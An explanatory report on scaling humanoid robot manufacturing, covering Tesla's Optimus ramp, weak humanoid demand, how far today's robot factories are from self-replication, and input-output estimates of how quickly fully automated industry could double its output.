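Tesla's production plans for its Optimus robot are the largest of any company. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first line at Fremont designed for a million robots a year, and a second in Texas designed for 10 million a year in the long term. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists both as under construction in July. In October Tesla changed the status of the Fremont line to "Early Ramp" but gave no capacity or production rate. Musk's most recent estimate is that Optimus could reach volume production around Q4 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

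| 2026 | Plan or target | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | production at Fremont later in the year | a few dozen a week, in small test batches |
| August | more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year | several hundred a week |
| October | 20,000 a week in a year or more | no figure |
| December | large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027 | no figure |

Both output figures and the target of 1,000 a week come from The Information. Tesla's own reports support the general order of events but give no production numbers. Tesla also warns in these reports that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

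To make 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would have to finish one about every 30 seconds, even if the line never stopped. With 78 actuators in each robot, Tesla and its suppliers would have to make more than 1.5 million actuators a week. In July Musk told Tesla's investors that Optimus would be "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made". A new electric car can use existing suppliers for its wheels, windows and mirrors, but Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla has had to build one or make the parts itself.

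Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said that the weakest point in the supply chain would determine output (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Defects could also limit output. If each of 10,000 parts had a 99.99% chance of being good, only 37% of the robots would have no bad parts. Testing would catch many of the faults, but someone would still have to find and replace the bad parts.

In September, The Information reported that robot hands broke easily, parts did not line up properly on the assembly line, and suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes. In October, a Tesla engineer called the hand one of the most difficult pieces of hardware and said that custom gears still raised reliability concerns (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Musk explained that fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but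 durable enough to survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin cannot heal.

Robot production is harder to expand because some of the design is still changing. A supplier that buys special tools for one version of a gear may have to replace them for the next. Adding assemblers or robots to the line would not solve this. Tesla may be able to speed up the design with AI, but it still has to run the robot's hands for months to find out how long they last.

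Durability affects both the demand for robots and the number available for work. Musk said that Tesla had to make sure its robots did not wear out after a month. If they lasted a month, a factory making a million a year could keep only about 83,000 in use, because its output would go to replacing worn-out robots. If they lasted five years, it could keep 5 million in use.

Tesla may also need better access to machine tools. In November, German company records listed a business with Tesla's name at the address of EMAG, a machine-tool maker that is looking for investors. EconoTimes notes that the records do not show whether Tesla owns the business.

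The current schedule is fast but has a precedent. Going from about 500 robots a week in August 2026 to 20,000 in November 2027 would mean doubling output about every three months. Tesla's Model 3 output grew faster, from about 20 cars a week to 5,000 in less than a year. A single new line can grow much faster than a whole industry because it starts from almost nothing and its equipment is already in place.

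There are still good reasons to expect delays. The Model 3 ran about half a year late, even though it had many ordinary car parts. Musk also predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, which did not happen. According to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Musk said on the October call that the full rate of 20,000 robots a week was "a year, maybe longer" away. The last quarter of 2027 is therefore the early end of that range. "Large-scale production" could also mean much less than 20,000 a week.

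Musk said in April that he expected production at the second factory, in Texas, to start around the summer of 2027, according to a transcript from Equibles. By then the Fremont line may still be far below its designed rate.

### Would anyone buy more robots?

If a shortage of parts or workers were holding back humanoid makers, they should have long waiting lists and be able to raise their prices. There is some evidence of this. 1X had taken more than 10,000 pre-orders by July 2026, about a year's output at its planned capacity. Boston Dynamics had committed all its 2026 production to its owner, the carmaker Hyundai, and to Google DeepMind. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost twice its revenue for all of 2025.

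Most customers have not bought humanoids to do ordinary work. Of the 5,500 that Unitree sold in 2025, about 70% to 74% went to universities and research institutes, according to Interesting Engineering. Only about 9%, or around 500, went to industrial uses. In October 2026, 财新网's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) described the robots as mainly for commercial shows and research, with no large-scale use in production yet.

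Unitree's accounts also suggest that buyers are not competing for scarce robots. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier but 9% lower than in the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 58% to 51%. If robots had been severely scarce, Unitree could probably have raised prices to protect its margin. This evidence is imperfect because Unitree also sells robot dogs, and a shift towards cheaper models could also have lowered the margin.

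Agility's factory, RoboFab, also suggests that low demand is limiting production. It makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, at most 5% of its target of 10,000. It may not yet have all the equipment or staff to reach that target, but Agility would have a strong reason to add them if thousands of customers were waiting.

Tesla is the first customer for its own robots. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 that will practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, because it has no large fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do. At full speed, the Fremont line could make that many in a week or less. After that, Tesla would need useful work for another million robots a year. According to The Information, the robots already in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and the current version is not the one Tesla plans to sell. Musk reportedly told investors not to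 expect large sales in 2027.

Weak demand also limits supply by discouraging suppliers from investing. A maker of roller screws has little reason to buy expensive grinding machines for orders that may never come. Without larger factories, parts stay expensive, so fewer customers can justify buying a robot. McKinsey puts the total cost of parts at $30,000 to $150,000 per humanoid today. It expects suppliers to invest heavily only when they can predict orders several years ahead and robot designs have settled.

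Demand therefore seems to limit the industry more than supply does, although individual companies may at times be short of hands or magnets. Demand is low mostly because few robots are useful enough. A cheap, durable humanoid that could do most factory work would sell quickly, and the shortage of reducers would then matter much more.

### How fast could output grow if robots became useful?

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. Their estimates for the end of 2030 are yearly rates, and the last column shows how fast output would have to grow to reach them.

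| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | How likely they consider it | Doubling time from 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable | 9 to 12 months |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 6 to 8 months |
| More than 15 million | only if things go unusually well | less than 6 months |

They got a higher range of 10 to 30 million when they applied past demand shocks to the same starting point. They lowered it because building new factories would take much of 2028, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

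The ranges follow closely from the assumed supply of reducers. Four times today's supply would be enough for 2 million simple humanoids a year, and 10 to 30 times would be enough for 5 to 15 million. A 30-fold increase between early 2026 and the end of 2030 would require supply to double about every 11 months. American makers of tanks and fighter planes increased output faster than that in the Second World War, so such growth is possible, at least with wartime backing. If most humanoids have hands as complex as those of Optimus, the same number of reducers would be enough for far fewer robots.

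These estimates also assume that people design the factories, build them and do most of the work inside. Denain and Rivière expect that robots will eventually speed up production by helping to make other robots, but only after the factories have produced the first few waves of robots.

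## Do robots already build robots?

Robots do some of the work in several robot factories, but people still do part of the assembly, and no set of machines can build a copy of itself without human labour. Companies use the phrase "robots building robots" loosely. It can mean any of these:

1. Partial automation: robots do some of the steps in a factory that makes robots.
2. Automated assembly: robots do all the assembly there, using parts that other firms or human workers have made.
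3. Self-replication: a set of machines makes all its own parts, tools, materials and energy, and uses them to build another set like itself.

A company that automates assembly still has to wait for its suppliers, so it gains little if the supply of gearboxes was limiting its output. A self-replicating set of machines would make its own parts, so its output could keep doubling until it ran short of land, ore or something else it cannot make.

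### A machine in a sea of parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the late 1940s. The machine follows instructions on a memory tape to build a new body, then copies the tape and puts the copy into the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape only has to describe the body. This answered the objection that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

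According to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the machine would move around in a "sea" of spare parts, pick one up, check it against the tape and throw it back if it was the wrong one. The weakness is that the machine is given its parts, and they are already quite complex. Von Neumann knew that complex enough parts would make the problem trivial. In an extreme case, a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would count as reproducing itself.

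In 2003 Suthakorn and colleagues demonstrated a semi-autonomous robot that assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds, according to *RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues. The robot used three assembly stations and a set of ready-made subsystems. Somebody first had to make those subsystems, so robots could not double their numbers every couple of minutes this way.

### How much can a factory make for itself?

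In 1979, a NASA working group considered how long a 100-ton factory on the Moon would take to make a million tons of solar cells. The group estimated 6,000 years for an ordinary factory and less than 20 years for one that could copy itself, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

A team at a NASA summer study designed such a factory in 1980. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, assemble them and extend a roof of solar cells. The factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

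Such a system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it makes itself. The system also needs the information to control all the work. Freitas and Merkle note that it must make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. If every copy needs 500 bearings and the factory makes one a week, the bearings alone will take almost ten years.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that earlier studies of space manufacturing had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%, though for factories that did not copy themselves. Engineers call the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", because the human body also needs small amounts of some things it cannot make. These parts might include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96% closure, rockets supplying a lunar factory would have to carry only a twenty-fifth of the mass.

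Complete closure would require much more soil than partial closure. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each ton of its own components. A design that used only 18 chemical elements needed 45 tons of soil. One that used 84 elements, in the proportions that American industry uses them, needed nearly 3,000 tons, because some of the elements are very rare on the Moon. But every design they examined reached 90% closure with 14 tons or less, so most of the soil would be needed for the last 10%.

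NASA never funded the project. The team had proposed to start with robots that assembled other robots from finished circuit cards and limb sections, and then from individual chips, motors and gears. After that, the robots would build the machines that make those parts. Today's robot factories are still working on the assembly stages.

Engineers at the University of Bath developed RepRap, a 3D printer that makes parts but cannot assemble them. In May 2008 a RepRap in Bath printed the plastic parts for a second one, which people assembled with bought motors, electronics and steel rods. The printer made 48% of its own parts by number if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded, or 13% if they are included. A closure figure therefore means little without an explanation of how the parts were counted.

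The thesis *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* estimates that design changes could raise RepRap's share to 67%, and that three new printing heads could raise it to 94%. RepRap would remain unable to make its motors, cable and some of its electronics for much longer.

The design spread quickly. Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. But Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reports that very few owners printed another printer, because a mass-produced one cost much less.

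### Why the last few percent matter most

Suppose a group of factories makes 95% of the value of a $30,000 robot and buys the rest from outside. Each robot then needs $1,500 of outside parts. If suppliers can deliver only $1 billion of these parts a year, output stops at about 670,000 robots a year, no matter how many robots are available to work in the factories. The general formula is

ceiling = yearly outside supply ÷ (outside share × cost of a robot)

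| Outside share of the cost | Outside parts per robot | Ceiling, robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | 67,000 |
| 25% | $7,500 | 133,000 |
| 5% | $1,500 | 670,000 |
| 1% | $300 | 3.3 million |
| 0.1% | $30 | 33 million |

Cutting the outside share from 50% to 25% greatly changes what the factories make, but adds only about 67,000 robots a year. Cutting it from 5% to 1% adds about 2.7 million.

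The last few percent also tend to be the hardest parts to make. Microchips top most lists of vitamin parts because the equipment that makes them is so large compared with the chips themselves. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains. A small self-copying factory would have to build all that equipment to avoid importing a few ounces of chips.

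Assuming a fixed outside supply is pessimistic, since suppliers would expand if robot makers placed large orders. But once output reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the outside supply does, unless the factories learn to make more of the parts themselves. If robot production would otherwise double every year, cutting the outside share from 5% to 1% delays the ceiling by a little over two years, and the ceiling disappears only if the factories make all the parts themselves.

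The example is too optimistic in other ways. It treats outside parts as interchangeable, whereas a shortage of one cheap chip can stop a whole line, as happened to Nexperia's customers. It also omits the outside parts in the factories' own machines, which wear out and need replacing.

### What happens in today's robot factories

None of the four robot makers below has a self-replicating factory. The Japanese company FANUC has automated the assembly of some components, while the other three are partly automated.

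| Company | What robots and other machines do | What people do | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | machine parts, assemble motors and amplifiers, test robots | some assembly, maintenance, programming | metal, chips, electricity |
| UBTech, Liuzhou | carry materials, help with final assembly | work alongside the robots | apparently most parts |
| Agile Robots, Munich | assemble much of each robot | hands and final assembly | parts from suppliers, including in China |
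| Figure, United States | apply grease, test battery cells | probably most of the assembly | individual parts from hundreds of suppliers |

FANUC makes industrial robots and machine tools, and has been automating its own plants for more than 40 years. In 1980 it announced a factory in which robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", according to Freitas and Zachary. It planned for 100 supervisors to oversee $70 million of output in the first year. By 1983 FANUC was using large numbers of robots to assemble motors (Hartley, 1983, *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*).

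FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* reports that robots do every step in making servo amplifiers, the units that drive a robot's motors, from mounting the circuit boards to the final tests. It also describes machining plants where robots load metal parts into machine tools through nights and weekends with nobody present. At the Tsukuba plant, 13 groups of robots and machine tools make robot parts in this way. If a camera fails to find a part, the robot tries again instead of stopping the line, according to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*.

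People still do some of the assembly. Workers at FANUC put together machine-tool spindles and heavy parts with the help of collaborative robots, which can work safely next to people. FANUC says it transports and tests its finished robots automatically, but does not say the same about assembling them.

Other sources describe FANUC as more automated. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), the president of FANUC Europe called production "almost completely automated and robotised". Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, reports that the production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. If this is right, it probably applies to machining and similar steps, since a line where people assemble spindles could not run for a month without them.

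FANUC also uses some of its own products to make more of them. Its robots load the machine tools that cut parts for more robots and for its moulding machines, and the moulding machines make plastic parts for its motors. But the factories it lists include no steelworks, chip plant or power station, so it depends on other firms for the things that would be hardest for a self-replicating system to make.

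UBTech opened its plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. It plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year there and says the line can finish one every 10 minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTech's humanoids unload, stack and carry materials alongside human staff. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that final assembly uses robot arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. These manipulators normally help a person lift heavy parts, so people evidently still do some of the assembly.

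The humanoids probably carry materials because they are not yet good enough for harder jobs. UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

At 10 minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of single shifts. Running day and night, the same line could make more than 50,000 a year. Parts, staffing or demand may therefore limit the plant more than line speed does. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which the new line could make in about four weeks of single shifts. Another Chinese company, Leju Robotics, has a similar planned capacity at its factory in Foshan but finishes one robot every 30 minutes, according to Shenzhen Government Online. That line would have to run for about 5,000 hours a year to make 10,000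 robots.

Each UBTech robot spends more than four hours in tests, which is longer than the interval between robots coming off the line, so at full speed the plant needs room and equipment to test at least 24 at once.

Agile Robots, a German company, makes industrial robots and a humanoid called Agile ONE in Munich. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines where robots assemble other robots, while people build the hands and do the final assembly. Tesla's engineers have also found hands especially difficult.

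Figure announced its BotQ factory in March 2025 and planned for the first line to have capacity for 12,000 humanoids a year. According to Figure's *BotQ*, the company would assemble actuators, hands, batteries and complete robots itself, and buy many individual parts from other firms. Machines would grease the gearboxes and test battery cells. Figure also planned for its humanoids to assemble some components and carry parts between stations in 2025, under human oversight.

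Figure later reported that it had made more than 350 of its third-generation robots and had gone from one a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. It credited custom software, better quality from suppliers and more than 150 networked workstations, and did not mention humanoids working on the line. At one robot an hour, a line that never stopped would make 8,760 a year, well below 12,000. Just over 80% of the robots passed their final tests the first time.

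### Why a robot will not copy itself alone

A single robot that made all its own parts would have to do the work of a foundry, a chip plant and a chemical works. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar consider such a robot unlikely. They expect a set of factories to copy itself instead, with many kinds of machines making parts for other machines and humanoids doing only some of the work.

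Tools are a large part of the problem, because they consist of parts too, and making those parts may take further tools. Suppose a robot contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making each kind add m new kinds to the list on average. Those new kinds need tools as well, and if m stays the same at every step,

total kinds of part = 1,000 ÷ (1 − m)

The total is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. Freitas and Zachary point out that if m is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. Using the same machines for many purposes keeps m low. A lathe can cut parts for robots, pumps and other lathes, so a large and varied group of factories needs relatively few new tools for each new part.

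A network also has the advantage of size. Some equipment does not work well below a certain scale. The smallest practical version of one chemical plant in NASA's lunar design weighed about a ton, and the factory needed two. Large factories can also use faster methods. When Figure replaced cutting with moulding, some parts that had taken more than a week took less than 20 seconds. Steel moulds are expensive, so they pay off only if they make many parts. A robot that built one copy of itself at a time would have to use a slower method such as cutting. Similarly, a factory could make a printer for less than a RepRap owner can print one.

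A company can own the whole supply chain of its product without having a factory that can copy itself. Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which made its own iron, steel, glass and engines and came close to making every part of a car. But cars cannot build a car factory, so to copy itself River Rouge would also have had to make its furnaces, presses and machine tools, and put up the buildings.

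Industry as a whole does make all these things. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who argued that American factories together can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The United States imports many machines and chips, so the whole world is a safer example. The world's mines, power stations and factories already have complete closure, meaning that together they produce all the parts, materials and energy they need. By reinvesting their output, they could in principle keep growing at what economists call the Von Neumann growth rate.

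Robots cannot yet build robots without people, who design the plants, repair the machines and do much of the assembly. A single robot maker can hire these workers from other industries, but the world as a whole has no outside supply of labour.

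## How fast could fully automated industry copy itself?

Under full automation, machines would do every physical and mental task in production, so industry could grow by building more machines without finding more workers. Several researchers have calculated how quickly a fully automated industry could double its output with otherwise unchanged methods, and their more careful estimates are around one to two years. These estimates apply to a whole economy, or to an industrial sector that makes everything it needs, not to a single product.

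### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The simplest method compares the price of a robot with the value of its work. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's research note, start from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would work three times as many hours, because it needs no sleep, and that good AI control would make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. It would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. If its owner spent the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double in about the same time.

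Binder estimates only six weeks. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock does about $263,000 of work a year, and Binder assumes it costs $30,000. The robot's work is worth almost the same in both estimates, so nearly all of the difference comes from the robot's assumed price. No current humanoid can do most factory jobs, so both prices are for a robot that does not exist yet.

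A payback time helps a buyer decide whether to get a robot, but it is a poor guide to how fast an economy can double, because the wage a robot saves depends on the machines it works with. A factory with an idle lathe may pay someone $30 an hour to run it, but if a million robots were added, there would soon be no idle lathes left for them to run.

Suppose a factory has $10 million of buildings and machines and ten robots that cost $300,000 in total, and it adds $5 million of value a year. The robots do work that would cost $2.6 million a year if people did it, so they pay for themselves in six weeks. But a copy of the factory requires $10.3 million of capital goods, and the first factory needs about two years to add that much value. If the robots were free, it would need only three weeks less.

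Davidson and Hadshar adjust their estimate for this. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots and factories has to double within one year, that year's robots must cover the whole cost of a new factory, so the charge per robot rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, the charge rises fivefold, but each robot also has nearly five times as long to earn it back as in the five-month estimate. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all.

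These adjustments lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would do the design, management and other mental work, which they suppose might be half the cost of a robot. They call the note rough and give this method less weight than one that leaves robots out and looks at factories directly.

### How long a factory takes to produce its own value

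American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures cited by Forethought. If all of that output could become new machines and buildings, it would equal the existing stock in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

This division leaves out compounding. Machines built in the first few months could help make more machines before the two years were over. If owners reinvested continuously, capital would grow at a rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 0.693 ÷ 0.48, or 1.4 years.

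It also leaves out depreciation, the loss of value as capital wears out and ages. American businesses, excluding housing, lost $2.83 trillion to depreciation in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Depreciation of Fixed Assets* (2025). The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts the value of their assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of that year. The loss was therefore about 8.4% a year, and an economy has to make up for it before it can grow.

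| Calculation for American manufacturing, 2022 | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No compounding or depreciation | – | 2.1 years |
| Continuous reinvestment | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| Continuous reinvestment, 8.4% depreciation | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| The same, if workers spend 47% of value added on consumption | 0.17 | 4.0 years |

The last row gives an idea of what automation contributes, since workers spend most of their pay on consumer goods. Even if owners reinvested everything else, capital would take four years to double, assuming they could find twice as many workers to use it.

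Factories may lose value faster than businesses in general, because they contain a lot of machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of posts, gives typical losses of 10% to 20% a year for equipment and 2% to 4% for buildings. If factories lost 15% of their value a year, the doubling time in the third row would rise to 2.1 years.

Davidson and Hadshar nevertheless conclude that the first doubling might take a year or less. They expect the gain from running automated factories day and night to outweigh the cost of robots. They also suggest that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The assumption that factories could run longer hours is fairly safe, but the estimated gain from better management is a guess.

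A larger problem with this method is that it counts only factories. Twice as many factories would need more power stations, mines, roads and railways, and the $5.4 trillion includes none of these. Also, much of the $2.6 trillion is food, medicine and other goods that nobody can use to build a factory. A better calculation has to track which goods each industry makes and which it needs.

### Recipes for a whole economy

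John von Neumann, who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines, published a way to calculate this speed in the late 1930s. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes an economy as a set of processes that turn fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others. Doubling a process's inputs doubles its output. The system is closed, so every input has to come from the system's own earlier production.

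Von Neumann looked for the largest growth factor that all goods can share. If the factor is 1.5, the economy must produce at least 1.5 times as much of every good as it uses up. At the largest possible factor, the goods that only just meet this condition are the bottlenecks, and they limit the economy as the machining station limited the pump factory.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this idea to input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. Binder arranges the data in three tables, or matrices, with a row for each good and a column for each industry. Every entry is an amount per dollar of the industry's yearly output:

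- A is the goods that the industry uses up, such as the steel in a car.
- D is the goods it needs each year to replace worn-out equipment and buildings.
- K is the equipment and buildings it has to own.

If x is the list of what every industry produces in a year, and people consume nothing, then

(I − A − D)x = gKx

I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so the left side is total output, minus the goods that industries use up, minus replacements. The right side is the new capital the economy needs if every industry grows at rate g. The two sides must match for each good separately, because extra steel cannot make up for a missing machine tool.

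The equation is easy to solve by hand for an economy with only two industries, machines and materials. Both industries need machines as capital, and 10% of those machines wear out each year.

| For each unit of yearly output | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up (A) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Machines owned (K) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Machines replaced each year (D) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

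Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year, which uses up 40 units of materials. The materials industry has to make 50 units, because it uses up 10 itself. The machine industry owns 80 machines and the materials industry owns 60, or 140 in total. Of the 100 new machines, 14 replace worn-out ones and 86 are left for expansion. The growth rate is 86 ÷ 140, or 0.61 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

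No other mix of the two industries grows faster. In the next table, the machine industry always has enough equipment to make 100 units a year, while the size of the materials industry varies.

| Materials made | Machines made | Machines owned | Machines left after replacement | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 128 | 67.2 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 100 | 140 | 86 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 100 | 152 | 84.8 | 0.56 |

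With only 40 units of materials, a fifth of the machine industry's equipment is idle. With 60 units, 8 go to waste, along with the equipment that made them. Binder's model finds the best mix in the same way for hundreds of industries. For tables like these, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that there is one highest growth rate and that every industry has a positive share of output in the mix that achieves it.

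If materials need twice as much capital, or 2.4 machines per unit, the materials industry has to own 120 machines instead of 60, and the total rises to 200. Of the 100 machines made each year, 20 replace old ones and 80 add to the stock, so growth falls to 0.40 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. The machine industry is as productive as before, but more of its output has to go into making materials.

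The example also shows more exactly why payback time is not doubling time. A later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines an industry's payback time as the time its capital takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including the amounts that other industries need along the way. The payback time is 0.93 years for machines and 0.70 years for materials. If all other goods were free, those times would allow growth rates of 1.08 and 1.43 a year. But the economy has to supply both goods at once, so it grows at only 0.61 a year.

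In the real data, the gap between payback times and doubling time is much larger. The longest payback time Binder lists for current technology is 41 days, for oil and gas extraction. Machine tools take 29 days and computing takes 10. Yet industry takes about seven months to double in the current-technology version of the model, which runs plants at emergency hours and leaves out offices and other things that only people need.

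### What the American figures give

For the full model, Binder uses 2017 American tables covering 398 industries, and adds data on how much capital each industry owns and how fast that capital loses value. The model includes $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, and about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry relies on but does not own.

If labour were free, this economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, the same as in the two-industry example. Its output would then be 84% higher after one year. The rate falls to 0.56 if the economy also has to build the robots and computers that replace its workers, and it rises if plants run longer hours.

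| How long plants run | Labour free | Robots and computing included | Robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling time with robots and computing included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
| Emergency hours, day and night | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 11 months |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

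These rates assume that people consume nothing, that ores do not get poorer, and that new plants start work without costly delays. Binder expects an automated economy to run between the last two levels. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do, but some machines would still have to stop to cool.

If both industries in the example ran a third longer, 105 machines would do the work of 140, and growth would rise from 0.61 to 0.85. The 0.85 figure assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however long they run. If they wore out in proportion to their output, growth would rise only to 0.82. In Binder's model, assuming wear proportional to output lowers growth by 2.5 percentage points at emergency hours and by about 9 points if plants never stop.

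The fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of industries from the present one:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at the highest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

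The first six industries make up about 10% of American output now and would make up 62% at the highest growth rate. Construction and machinery grow most in absolute terms because every other industry needs buildings and machines to expand. Binder warns against reading the shares too literally, since prices would change as the economy shifted towards heavy industry. The growth rates also apply only once the economy has this mix, which would take several years to reach.

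### Why workers cost so little to replace

Robots and computing reduce the growth rate by less than a tenth. The effect is small because a robot is bought once and lasts, whereas wages, which are about half of the value that manufacturing adds, are paid every year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a $30,000 robot works nearly all the time and replaces about four full-time workers, who each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages therefore takes about 10 cents of spending on robots. The computing needed adds another 5 cents, because Binder assumes that a server replaces about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

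In 2022, manufacturers owned about $4.31 of equipment and buildings for every dollar they paid in wages and benefits, so another 15 cents would increase their capital by about 3.5%. The increase for the whole model is probably larger, because construction would produce a fifth of all output and uses many workers and relatively few machines.

In the two-industry example, 8% more capital lowers growth from 0.61 to 0.56 per year, the same drop as in Binder's model. An increase ten times as large, 80%, lowers it to 0.30. When robots and computing cost ten times as much, Binder's model gives growth of 0.33 per year, a doubling time of about two years.

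This test covers many ways the assumptions about robots could be wrong. It allows for a robot that costs $300,000, or one that costs $60,000 but does only a fifth of the expected work. UBTech's humanoids, which are about half as efficient as a person, would fall within this range if they could do every job at that speed.

Short robot lifetimes could be more of a problem. If a $30,000 robot lasted only a month, replacing it each month would cost $360,000 a year, more than the $263,000 of work it could do in a year. If it lasted a year, the cost would fall to $30,000 a year, and the model's conclusion would probably still hold.

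The computing estimate is even less certain. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 median estimate that a machine could match a human brain with a quadrillion operations a second. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If the median is in the middle of that range, the top is 100 times higher, which would mean $5 of computing capital for every dollar of yearly wages. Manufacturers would then need more than twice as much capital as they have now. Doubling the capital in the two-industry example cuts growth to 0.26, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 years.

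There are good reasons to think the real cost will be lower than that. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, and a system that inspects welds does not need all the abilities of a brain. Binder also points out that AI is already far cheaper than people for tasks such as transcription and routine translation. But AI does these tasks well, so they may not be typical of the work that remains.

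### Does the answer depend on using American data?

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables with 45 industries. Germany had the lowest growth rate, at 0.39 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. Japan's rate was 0.50 and France's was 0.68. The average was 0.54, or a doubling time of 1.3 years. This average excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose rates were much higher because of problems with their data.

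The American rate was also 0.54 in this comparison, but 0.61 in the detailed model. Binder attributes the difference to the broader categories, which average industries that need a lot of capital with those that need little. More detailed tables might therefore raise the other countries' rates too.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to the American economy. It is weaker evidence that the method is right, because all the countries keep their accounts in similar ways and an error in the method would affect all of them. The comparison also leaves out China, where most humanoid robots come from.

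### What the recipes leave out

The model assumes that each industry keeps its present mix of inputs at any scale and any prices. This makes the estimate too low in one respect. Companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they use durable machines to save on workers. According to a later post in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. Companies could then return to methods that use more labour and less equipment. If labour were free, the input mix of American industry in the late 1940s would allow more than twice the growth rate of the 2017 mix.

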